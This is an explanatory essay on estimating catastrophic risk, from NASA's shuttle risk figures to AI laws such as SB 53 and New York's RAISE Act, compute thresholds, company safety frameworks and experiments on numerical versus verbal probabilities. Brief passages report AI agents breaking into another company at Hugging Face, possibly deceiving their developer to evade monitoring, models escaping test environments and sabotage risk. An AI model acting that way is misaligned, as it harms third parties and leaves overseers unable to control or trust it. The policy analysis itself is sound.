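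Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown only 24 times, all without a loss. So short a record is a good reason to doubt any precise figure for the risk, including 1 in 100,000. Even if the risk had been 12 per cent a flight, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 24 flights without a loss. To rule out risks above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

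Paté-Cornell and Dillon argue that probabilistic risk assessment is most useful when data on the whole system are scarce, because analysts can combine better data on its parts. They also point to the value of near misses, citing work by Stan Kaplan showing that analysts could already have inferred from the shuttle's near misses before 1986 that the risk was much higher than NASA estimated.

Feynman made a rough guess at the main engines' failure rate from limited evidence and showed his reasoning. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Since most of the early faults had been fixed, he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of failure at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

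The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to a 1988 review of shuttle safety, recommended that analysts show their uncertainty by drawing a curve of how likely each possible loss rate was, from 1 in 10,000 or lower to 1 in 10 or higher. The curve would be wide when there was little evidence. The appendix distinguishes this evidence-based "engineering" confidence from the "psychological" confidence that comes from believing oneself highly competent.

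### Calculation returns

After the accident, NASA cancelled every waiver for a critical item and reviewed its failure analyses. The Critical Items List grew from 2,369 to 4,686 items, which made it even harder to decide which to address first. In October 1986, a House committee said it was not clear how NASA could concentrate on the most critical systems without estimating their chances of failure. The 1988 review recommended that NASA adopt probabilistic risk assessment as soon as possible.

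Some people at NASA still thought the money would be better spent on strengthening the shuttle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply that somebody has to decide which part to strengthen first. In 1996 the head of NASA complained that the agency had spent billions of dollars on upgrades without knowing how much safer they made the shuttle, and ordered a tool to calculate the improvement.

The first trial studies found that a few items on the list accounted for most of the risk, and that NASA's earlier analyses had missed several important failure modes. Parts rated below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the total risk. Adding backups could also add danger. An extra auxiliary power unit, for instance, could leak hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode.

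The new estimates of total risk were much closer to the engineers' figure than to the managers'.

| Source | Chance of losing a shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Small studies before 1986 | 1 in several thousand |
| Working engineers before 1986 | About 1 in 100 |
| Galileo study after Challenger (launch phase; includes aborted flights) | 1 in 78 |
| First attempt at a full study, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
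| NASA's rough estimate, 2005 | About 1 in 100 |
| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The second shuttle lost was Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth in 2003. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been less than 1 in a million. With a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, that chance would have been about 39 per cent.

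NASA launched the Galileo probe in 1989 despite the higher estimate of shuttle failure. The later study had concluded that the probe's plutonium posed little risk to the public even if the shuttle failed about once in 78 flights. This suggests that NASA had not needed the optimistic booster figures to justify the launch.

The shuttle's risk changed greatly over its 135 flights, so the average is a poor guide to any one period. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model to earlier versions of the shuttle. It found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps, mainly after the two disasters had shown what needed fixing. Over the whole programme the risk fell almost tenfold, so if it was roughly 1 in 100 on the last flights, it was near 1 in 10 on the first. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a Florida newspaper's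 conclusion that the early odds were much worse than even the engineers had believed.

The reconstruction has the benefit of hindsight, since its model includes dangers that NASA discovered only by flying the shuttle. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the shuttle would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of surviving its first 24 flights. It could have survived despite those odds, but they are a reason not to take the early figures as exact.

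NASA's calculated estimates could also be too low. In 2005, it put the risk at about 1 in 100, more than twice its estimate from before the Columbia disaster, according to Broad (2005) in the New York Times. A spokesman said NASA now understood the shuttle better. Managers later used the risk model to help decide whether a shuttle was ready to fly and whether to send one to the Hubble Space Telescope, as the NASA presentation *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes.

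A good calculation also has to reach the people who can act on it. In the early 1990s a study of the shuttle's heat shield found that 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure. It also warned that insulation coming off the external fuel tank could damage the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. About a decade later, a piece of that insulation broke through the heat shield on Columbia's left wing.

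## What AI laws and company safety frameworks count instead

AI rules written since 2025 contain numbers for casualties, damage, computing power, revenue and reporting deadlines, but rarely a probability of catastrophe. NASA similarly ran the shuttle for years with a list of critical parts but no sound estimate of the total risk.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, sets safety and transparency duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. According to the text in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

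- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists these acts as alternatives to the deaths and damage. The statute requires both the act and the harm, so a model's escape counts only if it could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

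SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than most AI forecasts do. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times the number of people in SB 53's threshold. Someone could therefore think a model poses a serious catastrophic risk under SB 53 and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

While the bill was in the legislature, the casualty figure fell from more than 100 people in an earlier California State Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one. Legislators can settle such a number by agreement, unlike the likelihood of the harm, because it expresses how much harm they consider catastrophic.

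New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with New York's and California's.

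| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least four named types of risk, with no fixed casualty figure |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed to include those over 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | Providers of those models |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer's own estimate, in numbers or words |

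In both states, the large developers in the table must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and regularly report on risks from models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies. Developers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

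Neither law specifies how likely a risk has to be before it is "material". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of the RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly attack might well be foreseeable and material, but few people would call the attack probable. Changing the wording could therefore alter a company's duties as much as changing a number would, and a court might have to decide what the wording means.

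### A probability that the EU lets developers put in words

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a probability. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four types of risk that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk.

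Under the code, a developer can describe a risk with a range of percentages for its probability and a range of euros for its damage, with the words "unlikely" and "high impact", or with a single overall rating of "moderate". A developer can therefore comply without calculating a percentage.

The code also leaves the developer to propose how much risk is acceptable. The developer must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. It then has to justify the tiers, leave a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office can question this reasoning, but the code sets no maximum probability for the office to enforce. The 1936 flood control law, by contrast, set the result a project had to reach.

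### Why lawmakers count operations

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) appeared in an October 2023 executive order. President Trump later revoked the order, but the states kept the threshold.

A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text), then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. With 35 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Both states also count later training, which could push the first model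 over.

Unlike a p(doom), a count of the operations used to train a model has mechanical objectivity in Porter's sense, because it follows a simple rule. No comparably simple rule gives the chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A forecast of catastrophe would do badly on all three criteria.

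An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act included a second test, a training cost above $100 million, but the final law omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's legislators knew that computation was an imperfect guide to danger. They acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

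### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were under the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. Some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the company used. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

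Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year, and would fall below 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ therefore exempts increasingly capable models each year. It has become an anchoring device, like the climate sensitivity range, because the number stays the same while the level of capability it represents changes.

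McCandlish said that Anthropic had called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. This tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress at the estimated rate, so legislators would soon have to consider another cut.

Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53 anyway, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. But SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports only for models above the threshold. For a capable model just below it, the law only encourages a company to report incidents.

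According to IT之家, McCandlish cited the Hugging Face break-in as an incident that escaped regulation because of the threshold. A lower threshold might still not have covered it, because SB 53 requires reports of most incidents only if they cause death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents at Hugging Face had attacked another company, so whether the exception applied would depend largely on whether they had also deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

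Computation is still somewhat useful as a proxy for capability. A company that can afford 10²⁶ operations has the resources to build a very capable model, so a training run of that size is a good reason for a regulator to look more closely. The Anthropic statement mainly undermines the inference that a model below the threshold is safe to ignore. It also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the count, since they had Anthropic's figures wrong until the company published them. A regulator would need training records to count more accurately.

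The user backslashN called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing centres. Nesov thought this depended on how much computation the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching Anthropic's largest released model would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest methods. Monitoring would then still have some value, although the computation required will probably keep falling.

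AI companies have suggested other things to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pause when they reach shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, but noted that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and what companies use their computing power for.

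California may rely less on the threshold in future. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations from November for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as an open question for California.

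### "High", "Critical" and "low"

SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. Several companies had already done so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. To test for part of this ability, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it, the developer has measured a 20-percentage-point increase in the success rate. The test does not measure how many people would attempt such an attack or how many would be caught.

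*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha 2026) compares the different labels the big developers use. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI rates capabilities as High or Critical. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's. Google DeepMind's levels mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. All these definitions depend on what a model "could" or "may" do, and none states how likely the harm must be.

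Companies also sum up the remaining risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Its August 2026 report gives an overall risk level for each type of threat (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The underlying tests can be much more exact, but someone still has to judge what a score implies for the chance of a disaster. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

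These kinds of claim differ in how someone could disprove them. An auditor can recount the operations used in training. If a company reports that its model cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, an outside tester can refute this by getting the model to do it. But no single event can refute a risk rating of "low", because low risks sometimes lead to disasters and many high risks probably won't cause one in a given year.

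California and New York forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely rates a risk as low may therefore have broken no law, even if it turns out to be badly mistaken. The exemption is fair to honest forecasters, but it gives companies little reason to make statements that others can test.

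A company could make the rating testable by attaching a probability range to it. Suppose "low" meant less than a 1 per cent chance that a model would cause a defined serious incident within a year. Among 20 models rated low, the chance of two or more such incidents would be below 2 per cent, if the incidents were independent. Two incidents would therefore be strong evidence that the company's ratings were too optimistic. This test would not work for extinction, but it could work for break-ins or escapes from test environments, which have happened several times.

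Outsiders also need to see the evidence behind a rating. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to Anthropic published their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a February report by Anthropic depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, although Anthropic had asked for no specific redactions in that case. By contrast, critics of the 1975 reactor study could check its calculations and find the absurd estimate for the control rods.

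Mengesha suggests that companies may prefer vague thresholds because they leave room for interpretation. A precise threshold that triggers too early loses credibility and creates pressure to relax it, while one that triggers too late lets harm build up unnoticed. Anthropic's framework also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same capability threshold without them. That may make sense for one company, since its restraint achieves less once a rival has gone ahead, but total risk could rise just as each company relaxes its rules.

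### What a probability limit would mean

A more direct approach is to state how much risk is too much, as Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung advocate in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). One such rule could be that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because people ultimately care about harm and its likelihood. A risk limit also gives a company a reason to set a capability threshold at one level rather than another.

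"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies choose a risk limit, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base release decisions mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the main basis. The paper says regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit, and that the limit should have a more direct role in decisions if the estimates improve.

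A hypothetical limit shows what a regulator would have to decide. Suppose each developer may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an AI incident that kills more than 1,000 people. If eight developers are all exactly at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes such an incident over ten years is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or about 7.7 per cent.

| Yearly limit for each developer | One developer, ten years | Eight developers, ten years |
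|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

If the regulator instead started from the total risk, and wanted no more than a 1 per cent chance of such an incident in ten years, it could allow each of the eight developers a risk of about 1 in 8,000 a year. With 16 developers, the limit for each would have to be about twice as strict. A company that sets thresholds only for itself has no reason to make this adjustment, which is a strong argument for a public limit.

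The ten-year chance also depends on how the limit is worded. If the 1 in 1,000 applied to each model, and each developer released four models a year, the chance would be 27 per cent instead of 7.7. The calculation also assumes that disasters are independent. If all eight companies used the same flawed safety method, disasters would tend to happen together, which would lower the chance of at least one but raise the chance of several.

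Nobody could check compliance by waiting to see whether an incident occurred, because the eight companies would need about 3,000 years without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 8,000 a year. A regulator would have to rely on a calculation based on how an incident could happen, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it compares a plant with its safety goals.

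### Three attempts to build the estimates

Researchers have recently tried to supply such calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method engineers used on reactors, but an AI model has no pumps or valves whose failure rates they could combine. It can also develop new ways to fail that nobody put in the diagram. The researchers compare the model to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

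Their method therefore starts with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands reflect the uncertainty better than single percentages, but the assessors still choose them by judgement.

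Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start with an earlier problem, that nobody can give a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They propose that teams of writers produce detailed scenarios, which would move disasters out of the last group. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how often each disaster might happen and how much it would cost.

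In the simplest version of their model, disasters arrive at random at a fixed average rate, each causes a random loss, and the total is the sum of those losses. For example, a scenario with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and an average cost of $10 billion has an expected cost of $50 million a year. A detailed story can also lower an estimate, since an underwriter may notice an implausible step in it.

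Their model for this is American terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a specified time of day and with a specified wind direction. Because the exercise tells insurers to assume that the bomb goes off, it is good evidence that they can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate its likelihood.

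A third group has tried to connect test results with expert judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Malcolm Murray, Henry Papadatos and colleagues ran a pilot in which experts used results from Cybench, the test of hacking skills, to estimate probabilities. Later that year Steve Barrett, Murray and colleagues extended this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, estimated how an AI with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. A computer then combined the ranges of these estimates, as in the reactor study.

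This gives a test score a clear role in the estimate, and a critic can dispute each step. The weak point is inferring real-world performance from the score. A model that solves four-fifths of a set of hacking exercises may be much less successful against a company with a good security team, or more successful if it can make thousands of attempts. Using language models as extra experts may add little independent evidence, for the same reason that the answers from 241 models to the extinction question do not count as 241 separate opinions.

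### Would the numbers be falsely precise?

Critics of such estimates object that multiplying guesses produces a guess that looks like a measurement. Suppose an attack requires four steps, and assessors put the probability of each between 1 and 10 per cent. Multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in 100 million, and the highest 1 in 10,000. A limit of 1 in a million would fall between these results, so the calculation could not show whether the model was acceptable.

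If the errors at each step are independent, some will cancel out, and a reasonable range for the total would span a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000. But assessors who are too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about all of them. The Kansas laboratory is an example of how far a total can fall when analysts make favourable assumptions at several steps. A developer estimating its own model's risk would have a strong reason to make such assumptions.

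Advocates of quantification can answer, as defenders of forecasting do, that a verbal rating still rests on a guess about probability and only hides it. A "low" rating might mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If the evidence was too weak to settle the matter, publishing a numerical range would at least show that. A regulator could then treat a range that crosses the risk limit as a failure and require the developer to find better evidence or add safeguards.

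That answer is convincing if people use the whole range, but they have a poor record of doing so. The reactor study printed its uncertainty in small notes, and readers remembered its comparison with meteorite strikes. A report card with one combined score would be just as easy to quote without its assumptions.

The objection is weaker for harms that happen often enough to test forecasts. Insurers and police already record cyberattacks and fraud, so within a few years people could compare a forecast of AI's effect on these losses with what happened, although it would be difficult to tell how much of the losses AI caused. Accurate forecasts would be some reason to trust the same analysts on rarer attacks, but much less reason to trust them on extinction.

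## Experiments on how numbers affect decisions

Opponents of numerical risk estimates for AI worry that officials will trust a percentage more than the evidence warrants. Psychologists and political scientists have tested similar worries by describing the same risk to some people in numbers and to others in words. In the experiment closest to policymaking, people given numbers tended to be more cautious than people given words. No published experiment appears to have varied a stated probability of AI catastrophe and measured support for regulation, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

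### A hostage rescue in words and in numbers

American intelligence agencies have long preferred to express likelihood in words, and a 2015 memorandum told analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency not to use percentages. One common reason is the fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) turned this fear into three testable predictions. Numbers might make decision-makers more eager to act, more responsive to good or bad odds, or less willing to wait for more information.

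They tested these predictions on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and on about 1,460 members of the public online. Most of the officials were military officers, typically lieutenant colonels or colonels, and the rest were civilians from bodies such as the State Department. Participants read about proposed operations, including a raid to free three aid workers whom Islamic State was holding in Syria. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the suspected compound and that, if they were there, soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65 per cent and 80 per cent instead. Everyone then rated their support for going ahead and for waiting to learn more on seven-point scales.

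All three predictions failed.

| Group | People | What they read | Change in support for acting when the odds were in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National War College | 208 | Three operations, with varying odds | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| Air University | 199 | Hostage raid, middling odds | −0.81 |
| Public, online | 1,458 | Three operations, with varying odds | −0.45 |

At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11 when the odds were in numbers.

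For officials, though, the evidence of greater caution comes mostly from one scenario, a hostage raid. The War College group also considered a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Of the nine combinations of operation and odds they saw, only the raid with middling odds produced a clear drop in support, of 0.92 points. Two separate groups of officials reacted to the raid scenario in nearly the same way, which is reassuring, but numbers may not have the same effect on every decision.

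Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers made people consider the risks more carefully or just made them reluctant to rely on numerical judgements. A careful reader could learn more from the numbers. Multiplying 65 per cent by 80 per cent gives a 52 per cent chance of rescuing the hostages, barely better than even, which is hard to see from "likely" and "very likely".

The words and numbers may also have described different risks. The raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, which the study's conversion rule would turn into about 35 per cent. But an earlier review of how people understand such terms put "unlikely" at 16 per cent. If the officials read the word that way, the numerical version described a raid about twice as likely to hurt civilians. Some of their caution would then have come from learning that the analysts meant a higher risk.

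Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Percentages often reach legislators without such warnings, and the experiment does not show how officials would react in that case. It does contradict the claim that a number always gains undue authority, since officials who saw a number with the warnings did not rush to act on it.

A warning about the evidence for a probability is different from the probability itself. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) separate the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it, and note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define that confidence. Lohn's proposal to ask AI experts about their ignorance as well as their probabilities is one attempt to define it.

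### Numbers can make estimators overconfident

Using numbers did more harm in the second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, in which people produced their own estimates. The War College officials and 1,561 members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Roughly half the participants had to give a percentage, while the others chose from seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain".

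The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores were better. Officials who used numbers scored 14 per cent worse on average than those who used words. Among the public, the difference was 11 per cent. Those who used numbers did worse because they were overconfident. The officials' numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 per cent, compared with 19 points for the verbal answers.

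Part of the gap depends on how the researchers converted words into numbers. They had divided the scale into seven equal parts, so "remote" covered everything from 0 to 14 per cent, although many people use it only for much less likely events. With two other conversions, the officials' gap shrank to 6 or 8 per cent. The least accurate participants also accounted for most of the gap. Among the more accurate half of each group, using numbers made no reliable difference.

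*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied judgements by 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. These results are a reason to distrust estimates given on the spot, such as those from Schumer's 30-second round, but a weaker reason to distrust estimates from people with practice in forecasting.

### What rounding a forecast loses

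When practised forecasters express probabilities in words instead of numbers, information is lost. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into broader categories, including those that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

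This is consistent with the earlier experiment, which compared people who had to think in numbers with people who had to think in words. The tournament study started with numerical forecasts and measured how much accuracy they would lose if someone replaced them with words. A government could sensibly distrust an untrained official's estimate of 90 per cent and still lose accuracy by turning a good forecaster's 90 per cent into "very likely".

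The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which discussed the results with the researchers, reports that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. To see why, suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of many events a 1 per cent chance. If an editor changes every forecast to "remote", and readers take that to mean 7 per cent, the middle of the range from 0 to 14, the expected squared error rises by about 36 per cent. If the editor changes a correct 60 per cent to "likely", and readers take that to mean 65 per cent, the error rises by only about 1 per cent.

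Converting AI catastrophe estimates to words would lose even more detail. On the same seven-step scale, "remote" would cover the 5 per cent median from the researcher survey, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and Ng's 1 in 10 million. A legislator who heard only the word could not tell that the highest of these is 500,000 times the lowest. The tournament study shows that precise forecasts of wars and elections contain useful information, but it could measure accuracy only because the outcomes became known. It cannot show that the difference between 0.38 and 5 per cent is informative.

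Vague words have also misled people making real decisions. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a "fair" chance of success. According to an account that Friedman and colleagues quote, General David Gray, who had worked on the assessment, was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. He thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the main misunderstandings in the project.

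### How the public reads the climate panel

People misinterpret probability terms even when the terms have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" as 10 per cent or less. Earlier research had found that Americans misinterpret these terms. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested them on 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended.

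Combining words and numbers seems to work better than using words alone. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. People who saw numbers, alone or with words, came closer to the official meanings on all three measures and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Budescu (2016) recommended that the climate panel print a range beside each term, such as "Likely (65%–75%)", and let its authors narrow the range when the evidence allowed.

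An organisation can also choose better words for expressing probabilities. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built vocabularies from evidence of how people already understood each term. Readers understood these vocabularies better than those used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence bodies.

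These studies measured whether readers understood a probability, not what they would do about it. They are still relevant to AI companies' ratings. If readers also interpret "very low" as closer to 50 per cent than the company intended, a company that uses the phrase for a 1 in 10,000 risk may cause needless alarm. A company that uses it for a 5 per cent risk may get roughly the reaction that risk warrants, but only by accident. Printing a numerical range would help in both cases, provided the company had some basis for it.

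### Twenty per cent, or 20 patients out of 100

The form of a number can matter as much as the choice between numbers and words. In a 2000 study, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that patients like him had a 20 per cent chance of committing an act of violence, and others that 20 out of 100 such patients would commit one. According to a summary by the software company Turtl, twice as many clinicians refused to discharge him after reading the second version.

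*Communicating Violence Risk*, a later paper on the same problem, attributes the effect to frequencies being easier to picture. "20 out of 100" makes a reader think of 20 violent people, while "20 per cent" describes one patient who will probably be harmless. The effect appeared even though the clinicians were experienced in this kind of decision. But they were judging a hypothetical patient from one statistic, and a hospital would normally give them a much fuller record.

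Response scales also affect people's own estimates. Slovic and Monahan had found in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* that the scale they offered strongly affected how likely people, including forensic clinicians, judged patients to be violent. In the 2000 study, clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small values.

The experiment with college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite also asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent, while people who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, reports these figures and notes that they differ by a factor of 750,000. The second group saw both a different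 format and a list of rare events, so the experiment can't separate the two influences. It does suggest that many people have no settled belief about the chance of extinction, so their answers may depend mostly on how the question is asked.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The largest AI experiments tested stories about risk instead of probabilities. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation, as its critics often claim. Participants saw five headlines about AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none.

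Reading headlines about extinction did not consistently draw people's concern away from AI's present harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. People remained more worried about present harms whichever headlines they saw. The study measured opinions straight after reading, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts or whether legislators, who have limited time for AI bills, neglect one problem for the other.

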